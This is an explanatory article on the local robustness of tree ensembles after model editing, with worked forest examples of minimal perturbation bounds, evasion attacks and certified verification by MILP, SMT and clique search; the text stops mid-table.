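# Local robustness of tree ensembles after editing: perturbation bounds and certified checks

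## Tree ensembles, small perturbations and edits to a trained model

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees into one prediction. The two common kinds are random forests, whose trees vote, and gradient boosted trees, whose trees each add a number to a total score. Both work on tabular data, meaning records with named columns such as a patient's blood pressure or the amount of a card payment. In both kinds, a tiny change in one column can reverse the prediction. People sometimes edit a trained model so that it follows a rule it did not learn from the data. An edit meant for one group of inputs can also move the point where the prediction reverses closer to other inputs or further away from them.

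These models are widely used in finance and security. Among the 118 firms that responded to the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), gradient boosting made up 32% of reported uses of AI, more than three times the share of the next model type. Of the same firms, 37% used AI of some kind for cybersecurity and 33% for fraud detection. The share of boosted trees has probably fallen since. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) puts generative AI at 56% of reported systems, though Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys. Deep-learning models also now match or beat boosted trees in accuracy on small and medium-sized data, according to *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 tabular datasets.

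In security, the small change to the input may be deliberate. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, give the example of spammers, who look for the smallest change that gets a message past a filter. They computed the smallest change that makes each of several models misclassify a handwritten digit, and tree ensembles were the most brittle, although their accuracy was competitive. The result covers only one task and models that had not been hardened, but it is reason enough to ask how far an input can move before the prediction changes.

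### From threshold tests to boxes

*Watermarking Decision Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2024) defines a decision tree as either a leaf, which holds a label, or a node that tests one feature against one threshold and has a smaller tree on each side. At each node, an input goes left if the tested feature is at most the threshold and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf.

The inputs that reach a given leaf form its leaf box, a product of one interval per feature. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes these boxes from the root down. The root's box is the whole input space. A test of the form "feature t ≤ η" changes only the interval for t, which ends at η in the left child, unless it already ended lower, and begins at η in the right child, unless it already began higher. Each interval has the form (l, r], which excludes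 l and includes r.

*Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Huang, Zhao and Huang, 2020) includes a small tree that sorts iris flowers into three species. One path to versicolor requires petal length above 2.6, petal width at most 1.75, petal length at most 4.95 and petal width at most 1.65. The test at 1.65 makes the one at 1.75 redundant, so the path corresponds to a box with petal length in (2.6, 4.95], petal width in (−∞, 1.65] and any values for the two sepal measurements.

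Each input follows exactly one path through a tree, so the boxes of one tree cover the input space without overlapping. Boxes from different trees can overlap, which causes most of the difficulty in what follows.

The worked example from here on is a forest of three trees that labels card payments as fraud or legitimate. It uses two features, each on a scale from 0 to 10: the payment amount and the card's activity, which measures how many payments the card has made in the past hour. The last column lists each leaf's score for when the same trees serve as a boosted ensemble.

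| Tree | Leaf box | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amount ≤ 6 | legitimate | −0.6 |
| 1 | amount > 6, activity ≤ 2 | legitimate | −0.2 |
| 1 | amount > 6, activity > 2 | fraud | +0.9 |
| 2 | amount > 3 | legitimate | −0.3 |
| 2 | amount ≤ 3, activity ≤ 2 | legitimate | −0.2 |
| 2 | amount ≤ 3, activity > 2 | fraud | +0.5 |
| 3 | activity ≤ 7 | legitimate | −0.4 |
| 3 | activity > 7 | fraud | +0.8 |

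### Votes, scores and the margin

A random forest predicts the label that gets the most votes from its trees. For two classes, *Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2020) defines the output as 1 if more than half of the trees output 1 and 0 otherwise, so a tie goes to 0. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) instead defines a random forest by the mean of its trees' outputs. The two definitions agree when each tree outputs 0 or 1 and the cut-off for the mean is one half.

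The margin is how many more votes the winning label gets than its nearest rival. For a payment with amount 5 and activity 4, written (5, 4), all three trees vote legitimate, so the margin is 3. At (8, 6), tree 1 votes fraud and the other two vote legitimate, so the label is still legitimate but the margin is 1.

Boosted trees replace the vote with a sum. Training grows them in sequence, each new tree fitting the error that the earlier ones left, and the finished model has the form

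F(x) = F₀(x) + γ₁t₁(x) + … + γ_M t_M(x),

where F₀ is a starting value, t_m(x) is the value of the leaf that x reaches in tree m, and γ_m is a scaling factor. With two classes the label depends only on whether the sum lies above zero, and the margin is the distance of the sum from zero. With more classes there is one sum per class, and the margin is the gap between the highest two.

If F₀ is zero and the scores in the table include the scaling factors, the payment (5, 4) gets −0.6 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −1.3, which is legitimate by a margin of 1.3. The payment (8, 6) gets 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4 = +0.2, which is fraud, although a vote over the same leaves gave legitimate. The results can differ because one leaf with a large score can outweigh two leaves with small scores. The example forest uses voting unless the text explicitly mentions scores.

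### Why slopes are no help

Lay the boxes of all the trees over one another and the input space falls into cells. Inside a cell each tree returns the same leaf throughout, so the prediction is constant, and it can change only at a cell's edge. Tree ensembles are, as Chen and colleagues put it, "non-continuous step functions". The derivative of the output with respect to the input is zero inside every cell and does not exist at an edge where the output jumps. Attacks on neural networks commonly follow that derivative towards a weak point, and here there is nothing to follow. (The gradient in "gradient boosting" is a different one. It is the derivative of the training error with respect to the model's own scores, and it matters only while the trees are growing.)

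When an input lies on the edge of a decision region, an arbitrarily small change can flip the ensemble's prediction. The ensemble classifies the payment (6, 7.5) as legitimate by two votes to one. At (6.001, 7.5), tree 1 switches its vote to fraud, which makes fraud the majority. Increasing the first feature by only a millionth would do the same.

A large voting margin does not protect against this, because it does not measure how far an input is from a change of label. The trees classify the payment (6, 7) as legitimate by three votes to none, but a rise of 0.001 in both features crosses a threshold in tree 1 and another in tree 3, and the label becomes fraud. The payment (8, 6) has the narrowest possible majority, but its activity has to rise by a whole unit before the label changes.

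### The ball, r*(x) and certificates

Distance therefore needs its own definition. The ball of size ε around an input x is

Ball(x, ε) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε},

where ‖x′ − x‖∞, the L-infinity distance, is the largest difference in any single feature. Around (5, 4) the ball of size 2 is the square with amount from 3 to 7 and activity from 2 to 6. Kantchelian and colleagues also work with other distances, such as the number of features that change (L0) or the ordinary straight-line distance (L2). The L-infinity ball has the practical advantage that it is itself a box, so a comparison with a leaf box goes interval by interval. It has drawbacks as well. The result depends on how one scales the features, and if all the features are yes-or-no fields, every change has size 1 and the measure is useless.

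The minimal perturbation, r*(x), is the smallest distance from x at which the prediction changes:

r*(x) = min ‖δ‖∞ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

with f(x) for the ensemble's prediction. Strictly this is a limit, because a condition such as "activity > 7" leaves out 7 itself. The payment (6, 7) has r* = 0: its own label is legitimate, but there are payments with the label fraud as close to it as one likes.

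An ensemble is locally robust at x, for a given ε, if its prediction is the same everywhere in Ball(x, ε). An attack, which is a search for a changed prediction, can disprove robustness but can't prove it, because the search may miss a point where the prediction changes. Here the search found the payment (6.1, 7.1), which the ensemble labels fraud and which lies 3.1 away from (5, 4), so r* at (5, 4) is at most 3.1.

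A certificate is a proof that no input in the ball changes the prediction. In the ball of size 2 around (5, 4), activity is at most 6, so tree 3 always votes legitimate. Tree 1 votes fraud only for amounts above 6 and tree 2 only for amounts of 3 or less. No amount meets both conditions, so at most one tree votes fraud and the prediction stays legitimate. This proves that r* is at least 2, which leaves it between 2 and 3.1. With hundreds of deep trees, there are many more combinations to check, and an exact answer is hard to compute in general.

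Clean accuracy is the percentage of unperturbed test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly. Verified accuracy at a given ε is the percentage of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at that ε. Inputs that a verification tool leaves undecided count as unverified, so verified accuracy can be lower than the true percentage of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust at ε, but not higher.

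*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) calls a tree robust on an input only if its prediction there is correct and the attacker cannot reach a leaf with another label. Local robustness as used here does not require a correct prediction, so a fraudulent payment misclassified as legitimate can still be at the center of a large certified ball.

### Knowledge rules

The edits of interest write a knowledge rule into the ensemble. In the form that Huang and colleagues use, the rule is

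(fᵢ ∈ [lᵢ, uᵢ] for every feature i in G) ⇒ y,

where G is a set of features and y is a label. Every input whose listed features all lie in their intervals must receive the label y, whatever its other features are.

Suppose a bank's investigators have learnt that large payments on fairly busy cards are usually fraudulent. For the example forest they might write

amount ∈ [6, 10] and activity ∈ [5, 7] ⇒ fraud.

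The forest currently breaks this rule because it labels (8, 6) as legitimate. A rule of the same form can also describe a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that lets an attacker choose the output by planting a trigger in the input. Huang and colleagues write one for images of handwritten digits that assigns the label 8 if four particular pixels near the bottom right corner are white.

They also observe that local robustness is itself a rule of this kind. List every feature, let each interval run from d below the input's value to d above it, and take the current prediction as the label. For (5, 4) and d = 2 the result is

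amount ∈ [3, 7] and activity ∈ [2, 6] ⇒ legitimate.

A certificate at x proves that the ensemble already satisfies one particular rule, which is to keep the current prediction everywhere in the perturbation ball around x. A method that can write rules into an ensemble can therefore, at least in principle, also make it robust at x. Anyone doing this should first check that the current prediction is right, because otherwise the edit makes an error permanent.

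### Why people edit a trained ensemble

A small training set may lack things that an expert knows, and Huang and colleagues give the example of a doctor making a diagnosis. *FROTE* (2022) describes a method that brings experts' rules into a model by adding training examples. One suggested use is to correct wrong assumptions in the original data. In other cases, the owner wants to remove a fault from the model. The fairness paper of 2020 starts with a trained forest whose decisions favour some groups over others. Its method extracts the box of every path, works out how often each group should receive the favourable outcome, and then repairs the trees.

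Ownership is a less obvious motive. Chung, Lao and Zhao (2025), in *Robust Watermarking on Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, flip a boosted model's predictions on a few chosen inputs, so that the owner can later identify a stolen copy by querying it. They modify the existing trees and do not append new ones, because a thief could prune those away. This is delicate work in a boosted model, where each tree was grown to fit what the earlier ones left over. (The watermark of Calzavara and colleagues, for random forests, goes in during training and so is not an edit in this sense.)

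One variant from Chung and colleagues deliberately changes a prediction in the middle of ordinary data. It picks the record nearest the centre of a cluster, gives it a wrong label, and trains the model to keep the correct labels of its neighbours. They describe the result as "holes" in the decision boundary. If the edited model predicts the wrong label for the chosen record and still predicts the correct label for a neighbour, then r* at that neighbour cannot exceed the distance between the two.

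There are two ways to edit a trained tree ensemble. A white-box edit changes the nodes or leaves of the trees directly. A retraining edit, which the literature often calls the "black-box" method, adds examples of the rule to the training data and grows the trees again. Both are meant to change predictions inside the rule's box, but people who rely on the model also need to know whether predictions outside it have changed.

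The example forest has this problem. The investigators' rule and the robustness rule at (5, 4) cannot both hold, because their boxes share the payments with amount from 6 to 7 and activity from 5 to 6, which are fraud under the first rule and legitimate under the second. If the bank edits the forest to follow the investigators' rule, it loses the certificate at (5, 4), even though that payment lies outside the rule's box and keeps its label. Clean accuracy may not change, so the question after an edit is which inputs still have a fixed prediction around them.

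## Bounding the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction

For the payment (5, 4), an attack and a certificate have so far placed r* between 2 and 3.1. More generally, the distance from any input x to a point with a different prediction is an upper bound on r*(x), however that point was found. A verifier, a tool that produces certificates, gives a lower bound. An exact method gives r*(x) itself.

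Some verifiers only return yes or no for one ball at a time. Binary search can find a radius from these results by testing a ball, moving to a larger one if the proof succeeds or a smaller one if it fails, and halving the remaining range each time. Chen and colleagues use ten steps, which narrow a range of length 1 to about 0.001. If the verifier sometimes returns "unknown", counting that as a failure still gives a valid lower bound.

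The gap between the two bounds varies by dataset. Chen and colleagues computed both bounds and r* for boosted trees on features scaled to the range 0 to 1. On breast-cancer data, the lower bound averaged 0.208, r* averaged 0.210 and the distance found by an attack averaged 0.221. On a dataset of spam web pages, the corresponding averages were 0.0005, 0.00076 and 0.027. The attack, which used only the predicted labels, overestimated the spam model's robustness by a factor of about 35.

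An upper bound can also show that a claimed lower bound is false, since no true lower bound exceeds the distance to a point where the prediction changes. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) reports that one published method for neural networks, which estimates a lower bound without proving it, often fails this test.

### The exact radius of a single tree

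For one decision tree, Chen and colleagues obtain r*(x) directly from the leaf boxes. If a leaf's interval for feature t is (l, r], the change that x needs in that feature is

- 0 if l < xₜ ≤ r,
- xₜ − r if xₜ > r,
- l − xₜ if xₜ ≤ l.

The L-infinity distance from x to a box is the largest change that any single feature needs for x to reach the box. The smallest such distance to any box with a different label is r*(x).

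Tree 1 of the payment forest labels the payment (8, 3) as fraud. Its other two leaves are both labeled legitimate. The amount must fall by 2 to reach the leaf with amount ≤ 6, and the activity must fall by 1 to reach the leaf with amount > 6 and activity ≤ 2. For this tree alone, r* is therefore 1.

Computing all the boxes for a tree with n nodes and d features takes time proportional to n × d. Chen and colleagues reduce this to time proportional to n by computing the distances while descending the tree. Each test narrows the interval of only one feature, so the distance to a child's box is the larger of the parent's distance and the new change in that feature.

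### A forest with a radius of 0.3

From here on, a simpler forest replaces the payment forest as the worked example. Each of its trees has only one test. The forest has two features, f1 and f2, and chooses between two labels, A and B, by majority vote.

| Tree | Votes A if | Votes B if |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | f1 ≤ 0.5 | f1 > 0.5 |
| T2 | f2 ≤ 0.6 | f2 > 0.6 |
| T3 | f1 > 0.2 | f1 ≤ 0.2 |

At x = (0.3, 0.3) all three trees vote A. The single-tree algorithm gives the distance at which each one switches to B: 0.2 for T1, 0.3 for T2 and 0.1 for T3. The forest's label changes only if at least two trees switch.

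The quickest way to get a lower bound is to consider each tree separately and assume that any of them could switch together. T3 switches at 0.1 and T1 at 0.2, so a ball of size 0.2 or less can't contain two switches, and r* is at least 0.2.

Chen and colleagues give the corresponding bound for summed scores. Suppose the sum at x is negative, and let Vₖ be the set of leaves of tree k whose boxes meet the ball. If vᵢ is the score of leaf i, then

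max F(x′) over the ball ≤ Σₖ max {vᵢ : i ∈ Vₖ}.

If the right-hand side is below zero, no input in the ball gets a different label. The bound takes little compute, but it can combine leaves that no single input reaches together.

In the example, T1 votes B only if f1 is above 0.5 and T3 only if f1 is at most 0.2, so they can never both vote B. A majority for B must therefore include T2, which switches at a perturbation of 0.3, and either T1 or T3, which both switch at smaller perturbations. Hence r* = 0.3. Every input in the ball of radius 0.3 still gets A, because T2 votes A at f2 = 0.6, but every larger ball contains inputs labeled B.

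An attack might find the point (0.55, 0.65), where T1 and T2 vote B. The larger of the two coordinate changes is 0.35, which gives an upper bound. This bound is too high because the attack went further past the thresholds than it had to. The lower bound of 0.2 is too low because it ignores a conflict between two trees.

The payment (5, 4) has the same structure. Trees 1 and 2 can't both vote fraud, so tree 3 must cast one of the two fraud votes. Tree 3 switches at a distance of 3, so r* is exactly 3.

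With K trees of n leaves each, there are up to n^K combinations of leaves. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, and all known exact algorithms can take exponential time in the worst case. But for boosted stumps, which are trees with a single test, Andriushchenko and Hein compute exact minimal perturbations efficiently in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Each stump depends on one feature, so they can find the worst value of each feature independently. In the example forest, no value of f1 produces more than one vote for B, and f2 adds a second vote only above 0.6, which again gives 0.3. This shortcut doesn't work for deeper trees, because they test several features along one path.

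### Attacks that use the structure of the trees

Researchers were slower to develop attacks for trees than for neural networks. According to *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), an early method searched a single tree greedily, and later methods queried the model many times to estimate a direction of attack. These query-based attacks can run on any classifier, but they work poorly on tree ensembles because they move in small steps along the decision boundary. Many of those steps change nothing, and the attacks get stuck in corners where every small step leads away from x.

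Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, search over leaves instead of points. A leaf tuple lists the leaf that an input reaches in each tree. Inputs with the same tuple share a cell and therefore a prediction. The search starts from a point that the ensemble already labels differently from x and then repeats three steps:

1. List the tuples that differ from the current one in exactly one tree.
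2. Discard those whose boxes have no point in common and those that give x's own label.
3. Move to the remaining tuple whose cell is nearest to x, or stop if none is nearer than the current cell.

In the example forest, the search starts from the attack point (0.55, 0.65), so the current cell is f1 > 0.5 and f2 > 0.6. This cell is 0.3 from x, so measuring to the cell instead of the point improves the upper bound from 0.35 to 0.3. If T1 or T2 changes its leaf, the label goes back to A, and if T3 changes its leaf, the cell is empty. The search therefore stops at 0.3, which equals r*, although the search doesn't prove this.

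The one-leaf rule is a compromise between two simpler designs. The first moves the point into any other leaf of any tree, then reruns the whole ensemble to see where the point has landed. The second only crosses the nearest threshold in one feature at a time. On handwritten digits, using Euclidean distance, the first design found an average perturbation of 0.081 in 2.37 seconds, the second found 0.229 in 0.069 seconds, and the leaf-tuple search found 0.108 in 0.105 seconds. The leaf-tuple search saves time by examining only trees whose leaf boxes keep the current point from moving closer to x, since no other single change can shorten the distance.

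Zhang and colleagues compared the search with other attacks on boosted trees. SignOPT uses only labels. Andriushchenko and Hein's cube attack moves a few randomly chosen features to the edge of the ball and keeps the move if the margin shrinks. These are the average L-infinity distances:

| Dataset | SignOPT | Cube attack | Leaf-tuple search | Exact r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.258 | 0.530 | 0.235 | 0.222 |
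| Diabetes | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.195 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Particle collisions | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

On all nine standard boosted models, the leaf-tuple search found the smallest perturbation of any attack. It was between 13 and about 87,000 times faster than the exact solver, with the largest speedup on the particle-collision data. But on the two ten-class image datasets, its average distance was about twice r*. It did better on random forests, where its average straight-line distance was never more than 7% above the exact value.

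*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) divides the input space into regions with a constant prediction and gives an exact attack and an approximate one that searches only regions containing training examples. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the approximate attack took less than a thousandth of a second on the breast-cancer data and found a distance of 0.247, close to r*. On handwritten digits it found an average distance of 0.983, almost the whole range of a pixel. The attack can miss a closer region with a different prediction because that region may contain no training examples.

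### Attacking the same model many times

Measuring robustness over a test set means attacking the same model thousands of times. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found that these attacks mostly change the same features. In 10,000 successful attacks on each of two classifiers, one for digits and one for web spam, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the attacks.

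The method counts which features change in the first few hundred attacks and selects the most frequent ones. For each new input, it fixes all the other features at their current values and removes the branches that the input can no longer reach. It then runs an ordinary attack on the smaller trees. If the attack finds a perturbation that changes the prediction, the same perturbation changes the full ensemble's prediction, because the perturbed input cannot reach the removed branches.

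If the attack finds nothing, the result is inconclusive. In the example forest, with f1 fixed at 0.3, T1 and T3 always vote A. With f2 fixed at 0.3, only T1 and T3 can switch, and they can't both switch at once. An attack that varies only one feature therefore finds nothing at any distance, although r* is 0.3. Cascioli and colleagues limit this risk with a statistical test. They enlarge the set of features unless the test shows with 90% confidence that the method misses fewer than 25% of the inputs that a full search can attack. In practice, the method missed 7.5% of these inputs on average and 17.1% at worst.

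They also tested a mixed version, which runs the full search whenever the reduced one fails. They tried the reduced and mixed versions on ten datasets, with boosted trees, random forests and forests trained for robustness, using an exact solver and a faster heuristic search. On average, the reduced search was 9 times as fast as the full one (range 1.4 to 36.2), and the mixed version was 4 times as fast (range 1.1 to 20.5). They saw no consistent gain on datasets with fewer than 25 features.

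The mixed version finds a perturbation that changes the prediction within a given ball whenever the full search would, so it is safe for counting the inputs whose predictions an attacker can change at that size. It is less safe for measuring r*. The reduced search may return a point that is not the nearest one, and the full search then never runs, so the result is only an upper bound on r* even with an exact solver.

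### Random sampling

A simpler test is to draw random points from the ball and count how many change the prediction. If a fraction p of the ball changes the prediction, N independent draws all miss that fraction with probability (1 − p)^N. This probability equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/N, so if none of the N draws changes the prediction, the fraction is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. This bound is about 0.00006 for 50,000 draws and 0.015 for 200.

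This limits the volume of the failing region but gives little information about its distance from x. In the example forest, inputs with the label B fill about 4% of the ball of size 0.35, 0.8% of the ball of size 0.31 and 0.08% of the ball of size 0.301. This share falls towards zero as the ball shrinks to r*, so sampling tends to overestimate the radius. The error is small with two features, because even at size 0.301 about one draw in 1,200 changes the prediction.

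With more features, sampling can fail completely. Suppose the prediction changes only if ten features each lie in the top 5% of their range within the ball. This region fills 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³, of the ball. Fifty thousand draws would almost certainly miss it, and at a million draws per second the first hit would take about four months on average. An attacker who can read the thresholds could construct a point in the region directly. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) makes the same objection to using sampling to decide local robustness.

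How much a better search finds depends on the model. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tested a random forest that detects attacks in network traffic, allowing changes to 42 of its 82 features. At the largest size of change, the forest still detected 100.0% of the attacks after random changes. The rate was 99.8% under a search that tried both ends of each feature's interval. That search can miss a region between two thresholds, so Zaro also tried values just below and above the thresholds inside the interval, which gave 99.3%. An exact solver put the rate between 98.8% and 99.3%, with some cases undecided. The samples differed between methods, so the small differences mean little, but random changes gave nearly the right rate here because the forest was robust to the permitted changes. Zaro suspects that many of the forest's threshold tests use features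 the attacker couldn't change, but did not check this.

### Measuring how much of the ball fails

The share of failing inputs can be useful to know in itself. Webb and colleagues argue that r* is a poor guide to how common failures are, and that many applications can accept a small enough probability of failure. For rare failures, they replace plain sampling with multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. The method samples points, keeps those closest to changing the prediction, moves them at random to make new points, and repeats with a stricter threshold. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that survive each round. If one point in ten survives each round, 13 rounds give a probability of 10⁻¹³.

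Webb and colleagues tested this method on neural networks, whose scores change gradually. A tree ensemble's score changes in jumps, and a small forest has only a few possible vote counts, so the score would probably guide the method less well. The method also stops and reports zero once its estimate falls below a chosen floor, but this statistical result does not certify robustness.

For trees, the share can be calculated exactly. Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, assume random input noise, such as measurement error, with a known distribution. They cut the input space at every threshold of every tree, classify the centre of each resulting box with the whole ensemble, and add up the probability of the boxes that keep the original label. They warn against calculating this for each tree and averaging the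 results, because two trees may fail in different places. The obstacle is the number of boxes, which is found by adding one to each feature's number of thresholds and multiplying the results. The example forest has 3 × 2 = 6 boxes, while a forest with 20 features and ten thresholds in each would have about 7 × 10²⁰.

Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, present XCount, a tool that counts the boxes from which a change in chosen features can move the output by more than a set amount. It doesn't list every box, but splits the count into overlapping parts and estimates the total with a stated error and confidence. They ran it on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths from 3 to 6. A thin box counts as much as a wide one, so narrow failing regions don't disappear as they do in a volume estimate. The count covers the whole input space, so it can show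 that a model is fragile in many places, but it doesn't give a radius for any particular input.

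## How verification tools prove that a prediction stays fixed

The proof that r* = 0.3 at (0.3, 0.3) depended on noticing that T1 and T3 can't both vote B. Nobody can find such conflicts by eye among hundreds of trees, so verification tools search for them. Given an input x and a ball size ε, a tool has to settle one question:

Is there an input x′ in Ball(x, ε) with f(x′) ≠ f(x)?

A "yes" normally comes with an input that changes the prediction, and a "no" is a certificate. Some tools can also return "unknown".

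### Why no known method is fast for every ensemble

For a single tree, a verifier can read the answer directly from the leaf boxes. For ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The proof turns a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". Solving it means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause holds.

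The ensemble has one feature for each variable, and a value above 0.5 stands for true. Each clause becomes a tree that tests its variables one after another. Only one leaf corresponds to a false clause. For "a or not b or c", an input reaches this leaf if a is false, b is true and c is false. In a formula with 13 clauses, this leaf has a score of −13 and all the other leaves have +1. The scores add up to 13 if every clause holds, and to at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any clause fails. The ensemble therefore gives some input a positive score exactly when the formula has a solution.

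Restricting the search to a ball doesn't make the problem easier in general. The point where every feature equals 0.5 stands for "all false", and the ball of size 0.5 around it contains every combination of true and false. If "all false" is not already a solution, the score at the centre is negative, and the prediction changes somewhere in the ball exactly when the formula has a solution. The problem remains hard even for shallow trees, since the trees in this construction are only three tests deep.

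Anyone can check a "yes" by running the ensemble on the input that the tool returns, but no single input can prove a "no", so the tool must rule out every combination of leaves in the ball. The proof concerns the worst case, however, and Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the ensembles people train in practice may be easier than ones built from logic formulas.

### Writing the search as linear constraints

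Kantchelian and colleagues compute r*(x) with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their program has three kinds of variable:

- one for each threshold test, equal to 1 if the test holds at x′ and 0 if it doesn't
- one for each leaf, equal to 1 if x′ reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise
- one for the distance d between x and x′.

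These variables have to satisfy several constraints. Tests on the same feature must be consistent, so an input with f1 ≤ 0.2 also has f1 ≤ 0.5. The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1, and a leaf variable can equal 1 only if every test on the path to that leaf has the outcome that leads there. The sum of the leaf scores has to give a different label from the one at x. The solver then looks for the smallest d that satisfies all the constraints.

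For the example forest, let p₁ stand for the test f1 ≤ 0.2, p₂ for f1 ≤ 0.5 and q for f2 ≤ 0.6. Each tree has only one test, so the test variables already determine the leaves. T1 votes B if p₂ = 0, T2 votes B if q = 0 and T3 votes B if p₁ = 1. At x = (0.3, 0.3), the program is to minimize d under these constraints:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p₁ ≤ p₂ | the two tests on f1 agree |
| (1 − p₂) + (1 − q) + p₁ ≥ 2 | at least two trees vote B |
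| 0.2 − 0.2p₂ + 0.1p₁ ≤ d | d covers the change in f1 |
| 0.3 − 0.3q ≤ d | d covers the change in f2 |

Because p₁ ≤ p₂, T1 and T3 together contribute at most one vote for B. The vote constraint then forces q = 0, the constraint on f2 forces d ≥ 0.3, and the minimum is 0.3. The conflict between T1 and T3 follows from the ordering of two thresholds, so it has no separate constraint.

Solvers usually handle such programs by branch and bound. They first drop the whole-number requirement and solve the easier problem, which gives a lower bound on d. Then they fix one variable at 0 or 1, solve again, and discard any branch whose lower bound exceeds the best solution so far. Kantchelian and colleagues let the leaf variables take any value between 0 and 1, because whole-number test variables already force them to 0 or 1, so the solver has fewer variables to branch on.

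Stopping after the first step also gives a valid lower bound on r*. In the example forest, that bound is already 0.3. It is much looser on trained models. When Chen and colleagues tested boosted models for nine datasets, the average bound was between about an eighth and a third of the average r*. Stopping early also saved little time. On HIGGS, a dataset of particle collisions, it took 50 minutes per input, compared with 68 for the exact program.

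The program can include constraints that describe the data. If a table stores a category as several yes-or-no columns, for example, a constraint can require exactly one of them to equal 1. Without this constraint, the tool also searches records that could never occur, so it may report a prediction change that no real input can cause. A certificate obtained without the constraint still holds, since it covers the realistic records as well as the impossible ones.

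Kantchelian and colleagues handle strict conditions such as f2 > 0.6 by adding a guard value of 0.0001. This value is negligible for most models, but it would be over a tenth of the average r* of 0.00076 on the spam data from the previous section.

For some models, the solver takes too long to finish. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted model of 1,000 trees to resist attacks that change only a few pixels, and the solver was still searching after a day on a six-core machine. They instead gave it a starting point from a fast attack, stopped it after an hour and reported the best solution it had found, which is only an upper bound on r*.

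### Writing the forest as a logical formula

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) takes a logical formula that may contain numbers and inequalities and decides whether any values make it true. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, translate each test into a choice: either the test holds and the left branch applies, or it fails and the right branch applies. Each leaf sets the output of its tree. If W1 is the number of votes that T1 casts for B, its formula is

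(f1 ≤ 0.5 and W1 = 0) or (f1 > 0.5 and W1 = 1).

T2 and T3 get similar formulas, and F = W1 + W2 + W3 adds up the votes. Checking the ball of size 0.25 around (0.3, 0.3) means adding the conditions that f1 and f2 both lie between 0.05 and 0.55 and that F ≥ 2. No values satisfy all of these conditions. Since f2 is at most 0.55, W2 is 0, so W1 and W3 would both have to be 1, which would require f1 to be both above 0.5 and at most 0.2. The solver therefore returns "unsatisfiable", which certifies that the prediction stays fixed throughout the ball. For a ball of size 0.31, it would return an input with F ≥ 2, such as (0.55, 0.605).

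SMT's advantage is that it can express many other questions. A formula can describe two inputs at once, for example to check whether raising one feature while keeping the rest fixed can lower the output. It can also use other measures of distance or include background knowledge about the data.

A general solver is slow, however, because it isn't designed for trees. Ten trees with 64 leaves each have about 10¹⁸ combinations of leaves. Devos and colleagues therefore first remove the branches that no input allowed by the question can reach. If the solver still exceeds its time limit, they split the input region in two at the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable, and start again on each half. A "no" for one half certifies that half, even if the other remains open.

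### Turning leaves into a graph

Chen and colleagues developed a method specifically for trees. It builds a graph with a node for each leaf whose box intersects the ball, and an edge between two leaves if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so a clique, which is a set of leaves with an edge between every pair, contains at most one leaf from each tree. With K trees, a clique of K leaves is a combination that some input in the ball reaches. The ensemble is robust on the ball exactly when no such clique has a total score that changes the label.

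This relies on a special property of boxes: if every two of them overlap, all of them share a point. For a single feature, each box spans an interval, and one of these intervals starts furthest to the right, at l. Every other interval starts at l or earlier and, because it overlaps this one, ends above l. Numbers just above l therefore lie in all the intervals. Choosing such a number for each feature gives a point that lies in every box. The ball is a box too, so the shared point can lie inside the ball.

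Other shapes don't have this property. Three discs can overlap in pairs and still leave a gap in the middle, so checking pairs would not be enough for discs.

For the example forest, there are eight ways to pick one leaf from each tree. Two of them would need both T1 and T3 to vote B, and those leaves have no edge between them. The other six are listed here:

| Votes of T1, T2, T3 | Shared box | Votes for B | In the ball of size 0.25? | In the ball of size 0.31? |
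|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 0.2 < f1 ≤ 0.5, f2 ≤ 0.6 | 0 | yes | yes |
| A, A, B | f1 ≤ 0.2, f2 ≤ 0.6 | 1 | yes | yes |
| B, A, A | f1 > 0.5, f2 ≤ 0.6 | 1 | yes | yes |
| A, B, A | 0.2 < f1 ≤ 0.5, f2 > 0.6 | 1 | no | yes |
| A, B, B | f1 ≤ 0.2, f2 > 0.6 | 2 | no | yes |
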